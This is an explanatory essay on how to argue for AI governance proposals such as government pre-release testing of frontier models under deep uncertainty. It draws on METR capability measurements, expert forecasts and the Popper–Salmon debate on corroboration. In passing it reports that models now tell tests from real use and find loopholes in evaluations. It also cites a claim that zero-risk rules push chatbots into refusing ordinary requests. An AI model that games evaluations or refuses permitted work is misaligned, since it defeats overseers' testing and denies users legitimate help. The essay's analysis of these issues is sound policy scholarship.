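# How to argue for AI governance proposals under deep uncertainty

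## What an AI governance proposal claims, and why the evidence is thin

AI governance covers the rules and institutions people use to try to steer how artificial intelligence is developed and used. A governance proposal recommends a law, standard, treaty or company commitment for this purpose. Many recent proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Proponents have to argue for these measures before anyone can reliably say what the models will do or how well the measures will work.

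### The parts of an argument

A simple proposal is that governments should test every frontier model before its developer releases it. The case for it has five parts.

1. A capability claim: some frontier model can do something dangerous, or soon will, such as giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon.
2. A harm claim: if a developer releases a model with that ability, people will come to harm who otherwise would not.
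3. An effect claim: testing will prevent some of the harm, because the testers will find the ability and somebody will act on the finding.
4. A cost claim: the delay, the staff, the exposure of trade secrets and the later arrival of useful products will stay within some bound.
5. A value judgement: the reduction in harm is worth the cost, including to the people who bear the cost and gain little.

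A reader can accept any of these claims and doubt the next. In 2025, several developers tested new models and could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The tests left the capability claim open. A reader who accepts that claim may still doubt the harm, because an attacker would also need materials and equipment, and Bengio and colleagues find it difficult to assess how much such barriers still hold people back.

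The effect claim is also open to doubt. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and they find loopholes in evaluations, so a government test could miss a dangerous ability. A test also prevents nothing unless someone has both the power and the will to delay a release after a bad result. There is a little evidence on cost. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it typically needs at least one to two weeks for one round of its standard measurement of software skills. A search for dangerous abilities might take more or less time, and the figure leaves out whatever a developer loses by waiting. Two people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about the proposal if one cares most about a rare catastrophe and the other about patients who would get a medical tool some months later.

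With reliable numbers the argument would be a short calculation. Let p be the chance that a model has the dangerous ability, q the chance that the ability leads to serious harm if the model has it, r the share of that harm which testing prevents, H the size of the harm and C the cost of testing. Judged by expected value, testing is worthwhile when

p × q × r × H > C.

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.5, q is 0.1 and r is 0.4. The product is 0.02, so testing is worthwhile if the harm is more than 50 times the cost. An opponent who agrees on everything except q, and puts it at 0.01, would require the harm to be more than 500 times the cost. Value judgements enter through H and C, which put lives, money and freedom on a single scale, and through the decision to go by expected value. But the main problem with the calculation is that there are no agreed figures for p, q or r.

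### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used the word "risk" only for cases in which people can measure the probabilities. In his champagne example, a nearly constant share of the bottles burst, so a producer can treat the breakage as an ordinary expense. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases like that of a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory, who faces a largely unique situation and has no set of similar cases from which to calculate a frequency.

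Under deep uncertainty, people cannot give agreed or reliable probabilities for the outcomes of their options, and they may not have thought of some of those outcomes. The course of AI up to 2030 is an example. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, has drawn up four scenarios for it, ranging from stagnation to faster progress than today's. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) points out that the OECD presents these as plausible futures without assignable probabilities, and holds that current evidence cannot rule any of them out. The scenarios may also leave out some possibilities, since new capabilities sometimes emerge without warning.

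Uncertainty can be deep even when people make forecasts. Anyone can put a number on their beliefs, and professional forecasters do so about AI every month. Those numbers are useful, but the uncertainty is still deep if informed people's forecasts lie far apart and no long record of similar cases shows whom to trust. Deep uncertainty can also affect one part of a proposal and not another. A finance ministry can estimate the salaries of a testing office much as it estimates any other budget, but it can't use the same methods to estimate the chance that the office will one day catch a catastrophic model.

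### The evidence dilemma

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the 2026 edition, with contributions from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The edition describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to the risks.

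For pre-release testing, the first error might be a statute that mandates a fixed set of tests that measure the wrong thing, after which an agency and an industry organize their work around those tests. The second might be the release of a dangerous model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot recall such a model.

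Their own report shows how quickly evidence can go out of date. It draws on evidence published before December 2025, and in February 2026 it stated that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By May, METR had measured a model that succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about three hours. The comparison is rough because "reliably" is not a fixed success rate, but a law based on the February figure would have been out of date before most parliaments could debate it.

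Waiting will produce some of the missing evidence. Scams and non-consensual intimate images made with AI are already well documented, though nobody has good data on how common they are. For other risks, waiting may help less, because models that recognise tests make the tests less informative, and because developers have commercial reasons to keep what they know to themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates the second problem. METR's staff saw confidential material on how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI developer. They could publish their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed the redactions and described in general terms what they covered. Much of the redacted evidence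 had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain even with access to it.

Evidence about remedies is thinner still. Bengio and colleagues list two open questions: how far the emerging risks can be reduced in real conditions, and how to get developers to adopt the measures that would reduce them. They consider it too early to assess the new transparency laws of the European Union, South Korea and California in detail. The effect claim is therefore often the weakest factual part of a governance proposal, though public argument tends to focus on the capability claim. Bengio and colleagues recommend no policy, but Xavier recommends that institutions act on the best evidence available, state what they do not know, and revise their controls on a fixed cycle. This advice seems reasonable, but Xavier does not test it empirically, and a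 government can follow it only if its first measures are easy to undo.

### How far apart the estimates of AI capability are

Two figures from 2026, a measurement of what models do now and a forecast, give an idea of the spread.

The measurement is METR's "time horizon". Skilled people first attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. An AI agent then makes several attempts at each one. METR fits a curve to the results in which the chance of success falls as the human time t grows:

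P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log t)),

where a and b are constants for the model in question. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which the curve passes through one half. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure and found that the horizon was doubling about every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At the older pace the horizon grows a little more than threefold in a year. At the newer pace it grows tenfold.

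The 27 hours measure human work, not how long a model can run unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. The people METR times are professionals with little or no context for the task, like new hires, so someone who already knew the project might need far less time. At the 27-hour horizon, the model fails as often as it succeeds. The figure also does not necessarily carry over to other work. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) put horizons for mathematics near those for software, but horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower.

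Statistical checks support the trend in METR's time horizons better than the horizon estimates themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In a March note on modelling choices, METR (2026) found that reasonable alternative curves would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, warns against reading the growth as a steady climb, because on METR's earlier tasks, going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

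Results are more modest on work that is harder to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The newest models reached "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, though, up from "clearly below" a year earlier. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. The commentator Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google, and finds that the extrapolated time horizons are 33 and 41 times longer than the companies' own,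 at 80% success. That counts against careless extrapolation more than against METR's measurements, which METR has never presented as a record of ordinary work.

The forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026 from a survey taken in April and May. The institute asked about a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening before 2039 and 25% after 2065. Superforecasters, people with a strong forecasting record, said 2047.

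The 2050 date is therefore conditional. As a rough guide, multiplying the two medians gives about a 40% chance by that year. The survey also predates METR's November results, and the same panel had trouble with a much shorter-term forecast. Its experts expected the best 80% time horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, but METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

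Forecasting is still hard after a surprise. In March, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) revisited a January forecast that the 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, and judged it much too conservative. By then, METR had estimated one new model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November figure of 27 hours, on a different set of tasks, is close to the forecast Cotra had abandoned.

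The 27 hours and the year 2050 are compatible, because a model can be excellent at self-contained programming tasks long before any system beats strong professionals in every office occupation at a tolerable price. But forecasters who start from much the same public evidence still reach very different views of the near future. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, for instance, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. A proposal that makes sense only if one of these views is right is at least as uncertain as that view.

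Better measurement would reduce uncertainty about what a model can do, but it would not settle how much harm the model will cause. Bengio and colleagues note that an AI agent in one competition identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Attackers can use that ability to break in, but defenders can also use it to find and repair the flaws first. Which side gains more depends on how quickly organisations install repairs, who has access to the best models and what the police do, and a test of the model can't measure any of these. A poor test result doesn't show that a model is harmless either, because the testers may have failed to bring out an ability it has, and criminals already do damage with systems of modest skill.

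### The burden of proof

A burden of proof determines which side loses when neither can prove its case. In a criminal trial the prosecution bears it, so an unproved charge ends in acquittal. In the testing example, suppose government testers cannot tell whether a new model would help a novice make a weapon. On the same evidence, the model is released if the government must show danger before delaying it, but held back if the developer must show safety.

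There are arguments for either rule. Developers hold most of the evidence, as METR's redacted assessment illustrates, and a rule under which they lose when evidence is missing gives them a reason to produce it. But nobody can test a general-purpose model in every use, so a strict demand for proof of safety might block harmless models along with dangerous ones. A rule's effect also depends heavily on how much proof it requires. Developers would find it hard to show that a danger is unlikely and could not show that it is impossible.

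A burden of proof determines which side loses when the arguments are evenly balanced, but not what would count as proof for a claim about machines that do not yet exist. It remains unclear whether advocates of a proposal must give evidence that makes its five parts credible, or show only that it has withstood serious attempts to refute it. The philosopher Karl Popper and his critics disagreed about the same question for scientific theories. It is also unclear how uncertainty about AI capabilities changes the answer when decision-makers can act at once, prepare to act later, or wait, and different decision rules favour different choices.

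## Does a proposal need positive support, or only to survive criticism?

The philosopher of science Karl Popper held that observation can never justify a general theory, and that science can do without justification. On this view, called critical rationalism, scientists should guess boldly and then try hard to prove their guesses wrong. If critical rationalism also holds for policy, the case for pre-release testing needs only to survive criticism. Popper's opponents answer that a decision about the future needs positive support, meaning evidence or argument that makes a claim more credible.

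### Popper's answer

The dispute goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Someone who has seen only white swans cannot deduce that the next swan will be white. They cannot even deduce that it will probably be white unless they assume that the swans they have seen are representative, and nothing they have seen establishes that. Philosophers call the step from observed cases to unobserved ones induction. Popper accepted Hume's argument and concluded that scientists should not rely on induction at all. On his account, they propose conjectures, work out what the conjectures imply, and drop any that clash with observation. For example, they would drop "all swans are white" after seeing one black swan, but they could never prove it by seeing more white ones.

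Many conjectures may survive criticism. According to Frederick's *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction* (2020), Popper's followers prefer the survivor that explains more, or explains more simply, and has had more of its new predictions pass tests. Popper used "corroboration" to mean a report on how well a theory has stood up to severe tests so far. A test is severe if a false theory would probably fail it. Ten polite requests for help with a weapon would hardly test the claim that a model is safe, whereas a month of attempts by skilled attackers would test it severely.

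Popper argued that people should not rely on any theory when they act, because nobody can show a theory to be true. He thought they should still prefer the best-tested theory as a basis for action, since he knew of nothing more rational than "a well-conducted critical discussion". He also argued that people should expose a proposed action to the hardest criticism they can muster. Critics will draw on the best-tested theories available, so a proposal that ignores those theories will fail. If a proposal survives, it is rational to adopt it.

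A legislator who followed Popper would put the testing bill and its rivals through hostile hearings and vote for whichever one survived, without having to believe it would probably work.

### Salmon's objection

The American philosopher Wesley Salmon argued that this advice has nothing behind it. Salmon (1981), in *Rational Prediction*, points out that people make predictions for different purposes. A scientist testing a theory can learn a great deal from a prediction that turns out false. Somebody deciding what to do needs the prediction to be true. Popper's account may suit the scientist, Salmon allows, but it fails the person who has to act:

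1. A prediction needs a general premise, because reports of past observations describe only the past.
2. Observation rules out some general premises, but it typically leaves infinitely many standing, and these lead to incompatible predictions.
3. A rational prediction therefore requires a reason to choose one of the survivors. Popper offers corroboration as the reason.
4. Popper also insists that corroboration reports past performance only. If it told us anything about future performance, it would be a form of induction.
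5. Corroboration therefore gives no reason to expect better predictions from the better corroborated theory, and so no reason to prefer it as a guide to action.

Salmon is not asking for certainty. The complaint is that Popper supplies no reason whatever.

AI testing provides a realistic example of step 2. Suppose government testers have examined ten models, and later use has revealed no dangerous ability that they missed. One conjecture is that the testers catch dangerous abilities in every model. Another is that they catch them only in models that cannot tell a test from real use, and that the next model will be able to. If none of the first ten could tell the difference, both conjectures fit the record, but they have opposite implications for whether to trust the eleventh result. A Popperian would design a new test to separate them. That is excellent advice for a researcher who has time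 to run the test, but it is little help to a legislator who has to vote before it is done.

John Watkins, a philosopher in Popper's circle, had already tried to meet the objection. He imagined an agent who faces two incompatible hypotheses with equal stakes and has to act, since doing nothing is also a way of acting. Watkins argued that it is rational for the agent to choose the better corroborated hypothesis, "since he has nothing else to go on". Salmon replied that the agent has plenty of other ways to choose, such as tossing a coin, picking the hypothesis with fewer letters, or picking the one that comes first in the alphabet. Watkins must have meant that the agent has no other *rational* basis for the choice, but that assumes that corroboration is a rational basis, which Salmon disputes. Even if every other method is irrational, it does not follow that this one is rational. If no method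 were rational, a believer in fortune cookies could use the same reasoning to say that nothing is more rational than fortune cookies.

Salmon suspected that Popper was quietly relying on a belief that nature is regular, which would bring him close to the inductivists he attacked. *Criticism of Salmon on Popper* (2010), a post on a critical rationalist website, replies that this belief is one more conjecture, which people may keep as long as it withstands criticism. This addresses Salmon's suspicion but not step 5, because the two conjectures about the testers have also withstood criticism so far, and both are compatible with a regular world.

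If Salmon is right, a legislator cannot infer that a bill will work from the fact that nobody has refuted the case for it. They need evidence that bears on the future, such as a record of pre-release tests catching defects in medicines or aircraft, and some reason to think that AI models are similar in the relevant respects. Hume's doubt applies to this evidence too, so Salmon's argument shows only that Popper's advice is no better justified. Scientific advisers nevertheless use induction. In *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, Norton (2024) says science cannot do without induction and cites the US National Academy of Sciences and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which both defend their findings with inductive arguments throughout.

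### Three attempts to rescue Popper

Frederick accepts most of the objection. Advice to act on the theory that has best survived criticism makes sense only if one expects the theory to keep surviving, so Popper's advice relies on the induction he rejected. Frederick gives up the advice, keeps the rest of Popper's philosophy, and concludes that it can be rational to act either on the best-tested theory or against it. Scientists who try to refute the theory are acting against it, since they try to bring about something that cannot happen if it is true, and they are perfectly rational to do so. Kepler's optics, the most advanced of the day, ruled out the telescope, but Galileo built one anyway. Edison made an electric light that scientists had unanimously thought impossible.

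This gives a legislator almost no guidance, since they could vote either way on the testing bill however well or badly its factual claims had held up in the hearings. Frederick's examples are also unlike legislation. If Galileo had failed, he would mainly have wasted his own time and materials, while a legislator who acts against the best-tested theory risks other people's safety. Frederick remarks that someone who doubts Galileo's law of free fall can find better ways to test it than jumping from a tenth-floor window. But to prefer the safer test, one must already expect the fall to hurt, and on Frederick's account no past observation gives any reason to expect that.

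David Miller, a philosopher at the University of Warwick and one of Popper's students, takes the more useful position that people use theories to eliminate actions. In *Some Hard Questions for Critical Rationalism*, Miller (2014) says that Salmon and Popper both wrongly assumed that people act on the basis of theories, so that choosing an action means choosing a theory. An engineer uses the laws of mechanics to rule out bridge designs that would fall down, not to deduce a design. Miller (2007) argues in *Overcoming the Justificationist Addiction* that a policy needs no justification before it is adopted. Reason neither requires nor forbids its initial adoption, in his view, but keeping a policy that does not withstand serious criticism is contrary to reason.

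This describes fairly well how hearings eliminate bad bills. A bill that ordered developers to recall model weights from everyone who had downloaded them would be rejected once an expert witness explained that developers can't recall those copies. A legislator could follow Miller by asking whether anything already known would make each bill fail, and by asking again every year after it becomes law.

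Miller's approach is harder to apply when several options survive criticism, or when nobody has examined some of them. Miller's 2007 lecture, *Critical Rationalism in Theory and Practice*, compares treating a headache with aspirin, which people have tested, and with mackerel and marmalade macaroons, which they have not. Neither treatment is justified. Common sense favours the aspirin, but to prefer it because it worked before "looks horribly like an appeal to induction". Miller's answer is to criticise the macaroons as well, since biochemistry probably rules them out. The choice is harder to explain if people have tested both, and aspirin cures 99% of headaches while macaroons cure 2%, because today's headache might be among the 2% that macaroons cure. Miller suggests an explanation based on the price of insurance, admits to "grave doubts" about it, and invites the audience to say what is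 wrong with it. In the 2014 paper, Miller still thinks such decisions are perhaps the hardest problem for critical rationalists.

The admission matters a great deal for AI governance because legislators usually have to choose between one measure that experts have examined closely and others that hardly anyone has studied. It is sensible for them to prefer the one that has had more scrutiny, but Miller cannot yet explain why.

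Miller's account of criminal trials is more helpful. A prosecutor deduces guilt from testimony, expert evidence and common-sense generalisations, and wins if these premises survive the defence's criticism, without having to prove guilt in a sense that would satisfy Hume. Miller concedes that this sketch leaves out probability, and with it the usual standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Still, surviving criticism is a demanding standard when it applies to a complete argument that includes evidence. A prosecutor who called no witnesses and only pointed out that nobody had disproved the charge would lose. An advocate of testing who only points out that nobody has shown testing to be useless is in much the same position.

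Alan Musgrave, another of Popper's followers, restores a modest form of justification. He holds that the failure of our best efforts to refute a hypothesis is a good reason to believe it tentatively. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* lists Watkins among those who later made similar moves. Schramm's *Methodological Objectivism and Critical Rationalist 'Induction'* quotes Musgrave's view with approval and adds that the strength of the belief should depend on how hard people have tried to refute the hypothesis. Programmers reason this way when they try to break their own software in every way they can think of, and trust it more as the attempts fail. Schramm concludes that critical rationalism solves nothing in Miller's version and becomes a form of induction in Musgrave's.

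A legislator can work with Musgrave's version. It counts surviving criticism as a kind of positive support, and the amount depends on how able the critics were, what access they had and how much they wanted to succeed. On this view, a bill that nobody opposed gains no support, and a safety claim examined only by the developer's own staff gains a little. Musgrave does have to treat failed attacks as evidence about the future, which Popper forbade, but people do the same when they take aspirin for a headache because it has worked before.

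### Which possible harms count

Advocates of AI rules often claim only that a harm might happen, and it is not obvious what would support or refute such a claim. The philosopher Gregor Betz encountered this problem in climate science. *What's the worst case?* (Betz 2010) argues that scientists who can only list possible outcomes, without reliable probabilities, face a dilemma about which ones to list. *Varieties of Possibility* (Betz 2009) names the two options. Under "modal inductivism", scientists report an outcome as possible only if someone has shown it to be consistent with what we know. Under "modal falsificationism", they report every outcome that nobody has ruled out. The dilemma repeats the dispute between Salmon and Popper, applied to claims about what is possible.

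Both rules can have awkward results. Katzav (2025), in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, discusses the possible collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of ocean currents. Around 2010, the leading climate models could simulate a collapse this century only if researchers added about ten times as much fresh water as, by the best estimates, had caused past collapses. Advisers who waited for a realistic simulation would have left the collapse out, and Katzav considers it irresponsible to use an assessment that ignores it. Katzav also gives an example of the problem with requiring only that a possibility survive criticism. A six-year-old suspects that the child next door hacks an offline computer game at night, while the computer is switched off, and nothing the six-year-old knows rules this out. People who took every such possibility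 seriously would have too many to think about, including many that could not really happen.

If Betz is right, the IPCC leaned towards the stricter rule. In a 2009 abstract listed on PhilPeople, Betz calls the panel's preferred method "modal verificationism" and judges it unfit for scientific policy advice.

Betz proposes reporting different kinds of possibility separately instead of using one word for all of them. According to Curry's (2019) summary in *What's the worst case?*, a possibility is verified if someone has shown that it is consistent with our background knowledge. It is merely articulated if people have described it but nobody has shown it to be possible or impossible. It is refuted if it contradicts what we know. The table illustrates the scheme with three harms from AI.

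| Harm | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal clones a voice with AI and tricks a relative into sending money | Verified | It has happened |
| A novice makes a biological weapon with a model's help and kills thousands of people | Merely articulated | Developers could not rule out that their models would help, but nobody has shown that a novice could also obtain the materials and equipment and make them work |
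| A model deciphers an intercepted message that the sender encrypted correctly with a one-time pad, a random secret key as long as the message and used only once | Refuted | The mathematician Claude Shannon proved that such a cipher text, on its own, gives away nothing about what the message says |

A small change of wording can move a harm to another row. For example, Shannon's proof does not rule out a model stealing the key from the sender's computer. A harm's status also does not indicate how likely it is, since a merely articulated harm might be very probable and a verified one might never happen again. Under the scheme, a legislator can state honestly that the case for a bill rests on a harm nobody has shown to be possible, and critics can ask for more research on whether it is. The scheme does not determine how much to spend on such harms. Betz acknowledges that it also casts doubt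 on the standard rules of rational decision. For instance, the implications of a rule to prepare for the worst case depend on whether that case must be a verified one.

Katzav objects that Betz asks too much of a verified possibility, because no climate study can check a prediction against everything we know. Katzav would accept a possibility if nobody knows it to be false and if it fits knowledge that at least roughly captures the circumstances and mechanisms in its field. For example, climate scientists accepted that greenhouse gas emissions might delay the next ice age only after moderately detailed models of the Earth reproduced the delay. In the weapon example, advocates would have to explain at which steps the model replaces an expert and how the novice gets through the others. They can try to do that, but it would be much harder for systems far more capable than today's, since nobody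 has even a rough theory of how those would behave. Katzav's test would therefore class many of the gravest AI harms as matters about which we are close to ignorant. Waiting for a better theory is tolerable for an ice age thousands of years away, but it may not be for AI systems that could arrive in a few years.

### Doing nothing also has premises

Hearings on a testing bill usually scrutinize only the bill. But Watkins's remark that inaction is a way of acting applies to parliaments too. Someone who votes against the bill may be assuming that developers' own tests will find any dangerous abilities, that developers will delay a profitable product after a bad result, or that any damage can be repaired afterwards. Critics can challenge these assumptions just as they challenge the bill's.

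In a 1969 article, the economist Harold Demsetz called the failure to make this comparison the "nirvana" approach to policy. Analysts who take it find a gap between the real world and an ideal one and conclude that the real world is inefficient, even though the ideal may be unachievable. In *Nirvana AI Governance*, Zhang (2025) argues that proposals for governing AI commit three fallacies that Demsetz described. The first is to infer from companies' interest in profit that governments would control the risks better, without asking whether governments have the expertise, information or speed to do so. The second is to overlook the drawbacks of the remedy. Zhang's example is an article of China's 2023 measures on generative AI, which Zhang reads as demanding zero risk and so pushing chatbots into refusing ordinary requests. The third is to hold AI to a standard that real people don't meet,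 for instance by demanding fuller explanations from machines than anyone expects from a human official.

Zhang concludes that anyone who makes a proposal should compare it rigorously with the status quo. That is good advice, but nearly all of the essay's examples are criticisms of regulation, and opponents of regulation can commit the fallacy just as easily. Someone who lists the failings of regulators and infers that the market will do better is also comparing a real institution with an imaginary one. Zhang comes close to this in arguing that companies under enough market pressure will voluntarily make their systems safer. Zhang adds that self-regulation works especially well when users can see the improvement and want it. Users can see whether a chatbot gives them wrong answers but not whether it would help a stranger build a weapon, so by Zhang's own condition the argument is weakest for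 the harms that pre-release testing is meant to prevent.

The need to compare options also complicates Miller's rule that people should discard a policy that fails serious criticism. Every option, including doing nothing, fails some serious criticism, and a legislator cannot discard them all. A testing bill with known faults may still be better than the present arrangements. Legislators therefore have to judge which option fails least badly, and critical rationalists have not settled how to judge this even for scientific theories. Miller agrees that some refuted theories have done much better in tests than others, but offers only a tentative way to measure the difference.

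### Coercion, cost and reversibility

Scientists can be bold because a false theory usually does little harm before someone refutes it. Miller's Oxford lecture contrasts this with practical life, where mistakes are harder to undo and some are irreversible. On this view, the best practical proposals are those that people can withdraw and whose unwanted consequences they can reverse.

Popper called this approach piecemeal social engineering. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he contrasted it with "utopian" engineering, the attempt to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint. The piecemeal reformer targets a particular evil with a limited measure, compares the results with what was expected, and corrects the measure. Someone who changes everything at once cannot make such corrections, because nobody can tell which change caused a problem. A piecemeal version of the testing proposal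 might cover a few developers and one kind of danger for two years. If the testers found nothing that the developers had missed, the legislature could change the tests or let the law lapse. The losses would be two years of salaries and delays to some products.

Popper's piecemeal engineering works only if people can notice a mistake in time and repair the damage. Both conditions can fail for AI. A policy that risks a rare catastrophe can seem to work for years before the catastrophe happens, and nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public. Popper's method is therefore a good argument for limited and repealable laws. It does not show that having no law is the cautious choice, because a government that lets developers release whatever they like is also running an experiment, and may not be able to undo the result.

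Another difference between laws and theories is that laws bind people who reject the reasoning behind them. A physicist can ignore a rival's theory, but a developer who thinks a testing law is nonsense must still comply or be fined, and can fairly ask for a better reason than that nobody has refuted the case for the law. This is a moral argument for positive support, and it would stand even if Popper were right about science. It also applies to the release of a model. People who might die in an attack that the model helped carry out did not agree to its release, so they too can fairly ask for more than an unrefuted assurance that it is safe.

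### Should the required support rise with the stakes?

Many people will be drawn to a view between Popper's and Salmon's. A cheap measure that a legislature can easily repeal needs only to survive criticism, while an expensive or permanent one needs strong positive support. A short calculation lends the view some backing. Suppose a law rests on a single doubtful premise. Let p be the probability that the premise is true, B the net benefit of the law if it is true, and C the net loss if it is false. The law has a positive expected value when pB > (1 − p)C, which is the same as

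p > C / (B + C).

Suppose the law costs 1 unit for each year it stays in force, and B is 20. If the legislature would notice a mistake and repeal the law after two years, C is 2, and the law is worth passing when p is above about 0.09. If the law would stay in force for twenty years regardless, C is 20 and p has to exceed 0.5, so a law that is harder to reverse needs a much more credible premise.

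Without an agreed figure for p, the formula indicates a direction but cannot settle a vote. It does show that the threshold depends on B as well as C, which the intermediate view, as people usually put it, leaves out. Even a burdensome law may need little support if it would prevent something terrible, while a light one may need a lot if it would achieve almost nothing. A rule that considers only the law's burdens will favour inaction, because it ignores the harm of not having the law.

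The intermediate view also takes a side in the philosophical dispute. If required support can rise, support must come in degrees, and past tests must count as evidence about how the law will perform. Strict Popperians reject this, but they can still say that people should criticise a proposal harder before adopting it if a mistake would do serious harm. This needs no induction, because a longer search has more chances of finding any fault that exists. In practice, both views send a bill that could do serious harm back for more scrutiny. If the bill survives, the legislator has some reason to expect it to work on the intermediate view, but not on the strict Popperian one.

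Advocates who ask for a lower standard of support because a measure is temporary need to defend their prediction that it will be politically easy to reverse. A law with an expiry date can still be hard to undo, because the agency enforcing it has staff who want to keep their jobs, companies that have paid to comply may welcome a rule that keeps out smaller rivals, and the legislature can renew the law without reviewing it.

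Surviving criticism is not enough to justify even an inexpensive proposal. A legislature could think up thousands of inexpensive AI rules that nobody has refuted, many of them because nobody has tried. It cannot pass them all, and small costs add up. To choose one, it needs some reason to think that this rule would do more good than the others, which is Salmon's objection on a smaller scale. The reason can be modest. For a rule that developers must report their test results to a regulator, it might be enough that regulators in other industries have used such reports to find faults.

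The view gives the least guidance when both choices are hard to undo. For example, a legislature might consider permanently banning a line of research because it could produce a model that nobody could recall. Opponents can demand strong support for a permanent ban, and advocates can demand equally strong support for an irreversible release. Perhaps neither side has it. The legislature must still choose unless it can find a temporary measure that keeps both options open, and its choice will depend on how it weighs outcomes whose probabilities it does not know.

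## How uncertainty about AI capabilities bears on acting, preparing or waiting

A government that does not know what AI systems will be able to do in three years can wait, prepare or act. If it waits, developers remain subject only to existing laws. If it prepares, it hires experts, collects information and works out what powers it may need. If it acts, it restricts the development or release of advanced AI now. Uncertainty alone does not justify either waiting or acting, though people sometimes give it as their only reason for one or the other.

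### Two bad inferences from ignorance

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes the argument that AI will be fine because nobody can predict how it will turn out. He attributes the argument to the economist Tyler Cowen, who writes the blog Marginal Revolution (the "MR" of the title), and looks for a version of it that works.

Alexander argues that any estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone depends on the comparison chosen. None of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture wiped out humanity, which suggests a very low chance. But on about a dozen occasions a more intelligent species succeeded an earlier one, and by Alexander's account the earlier one died out each time, which suggests a much higher chance. Nor does extinction have a 1% chance just because it is one of perhaps a hundred possible outcomes. If it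 did, people who saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching could make themselves safer by thinking up more harmless reasons for its visit. A lack of proof doesn't reduce the chance of a danger to zero either. Alexander recalls doctors who reassured the public that there was no evidence of the new coronavirus spreading between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

Alexander puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 33%, and holds that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. But ignorance doesn't justify any particular number, whether comforting or alarming. Alexander's rule has the same flaw as counting scenarios. A person with no information would give "AI will kill many people" a probability of 50%, but only a third if they split the future into many deaths, a few deaths and none. The American legal scholar Cass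 Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls the practice of treating unknown probabilities as equal "essentially arbitrary".

Cowen's own argument is better than the fallacy. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) recommends "radical agnosticism" about all specific long-run scenarios, but supports work on making AI systems do what people intend, and has funded some of it. For decades most Americans have enjoyed physical safety and slow technological change, and Cowen thinks this calm is ending whatever anyone does about AI. Cowen therefore argues that a country that holds back will face upheaval anyway, with fewer benefits than one that goes ahead. Cowen adds that AI might help people deal with other threats to human survival, that delay would favour China, and that no international agreement is in prospect.

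All of these are forecasts, and Cowen also says that nobody can foresee even the medium-term effects of a radical technology. If he can still expect the good to considerably outweigh the bad, pessimists can argue for the reverse. The comparison also doesn't settle how to go ahead, since someone who accepts all of it could still want governments to test models before release.

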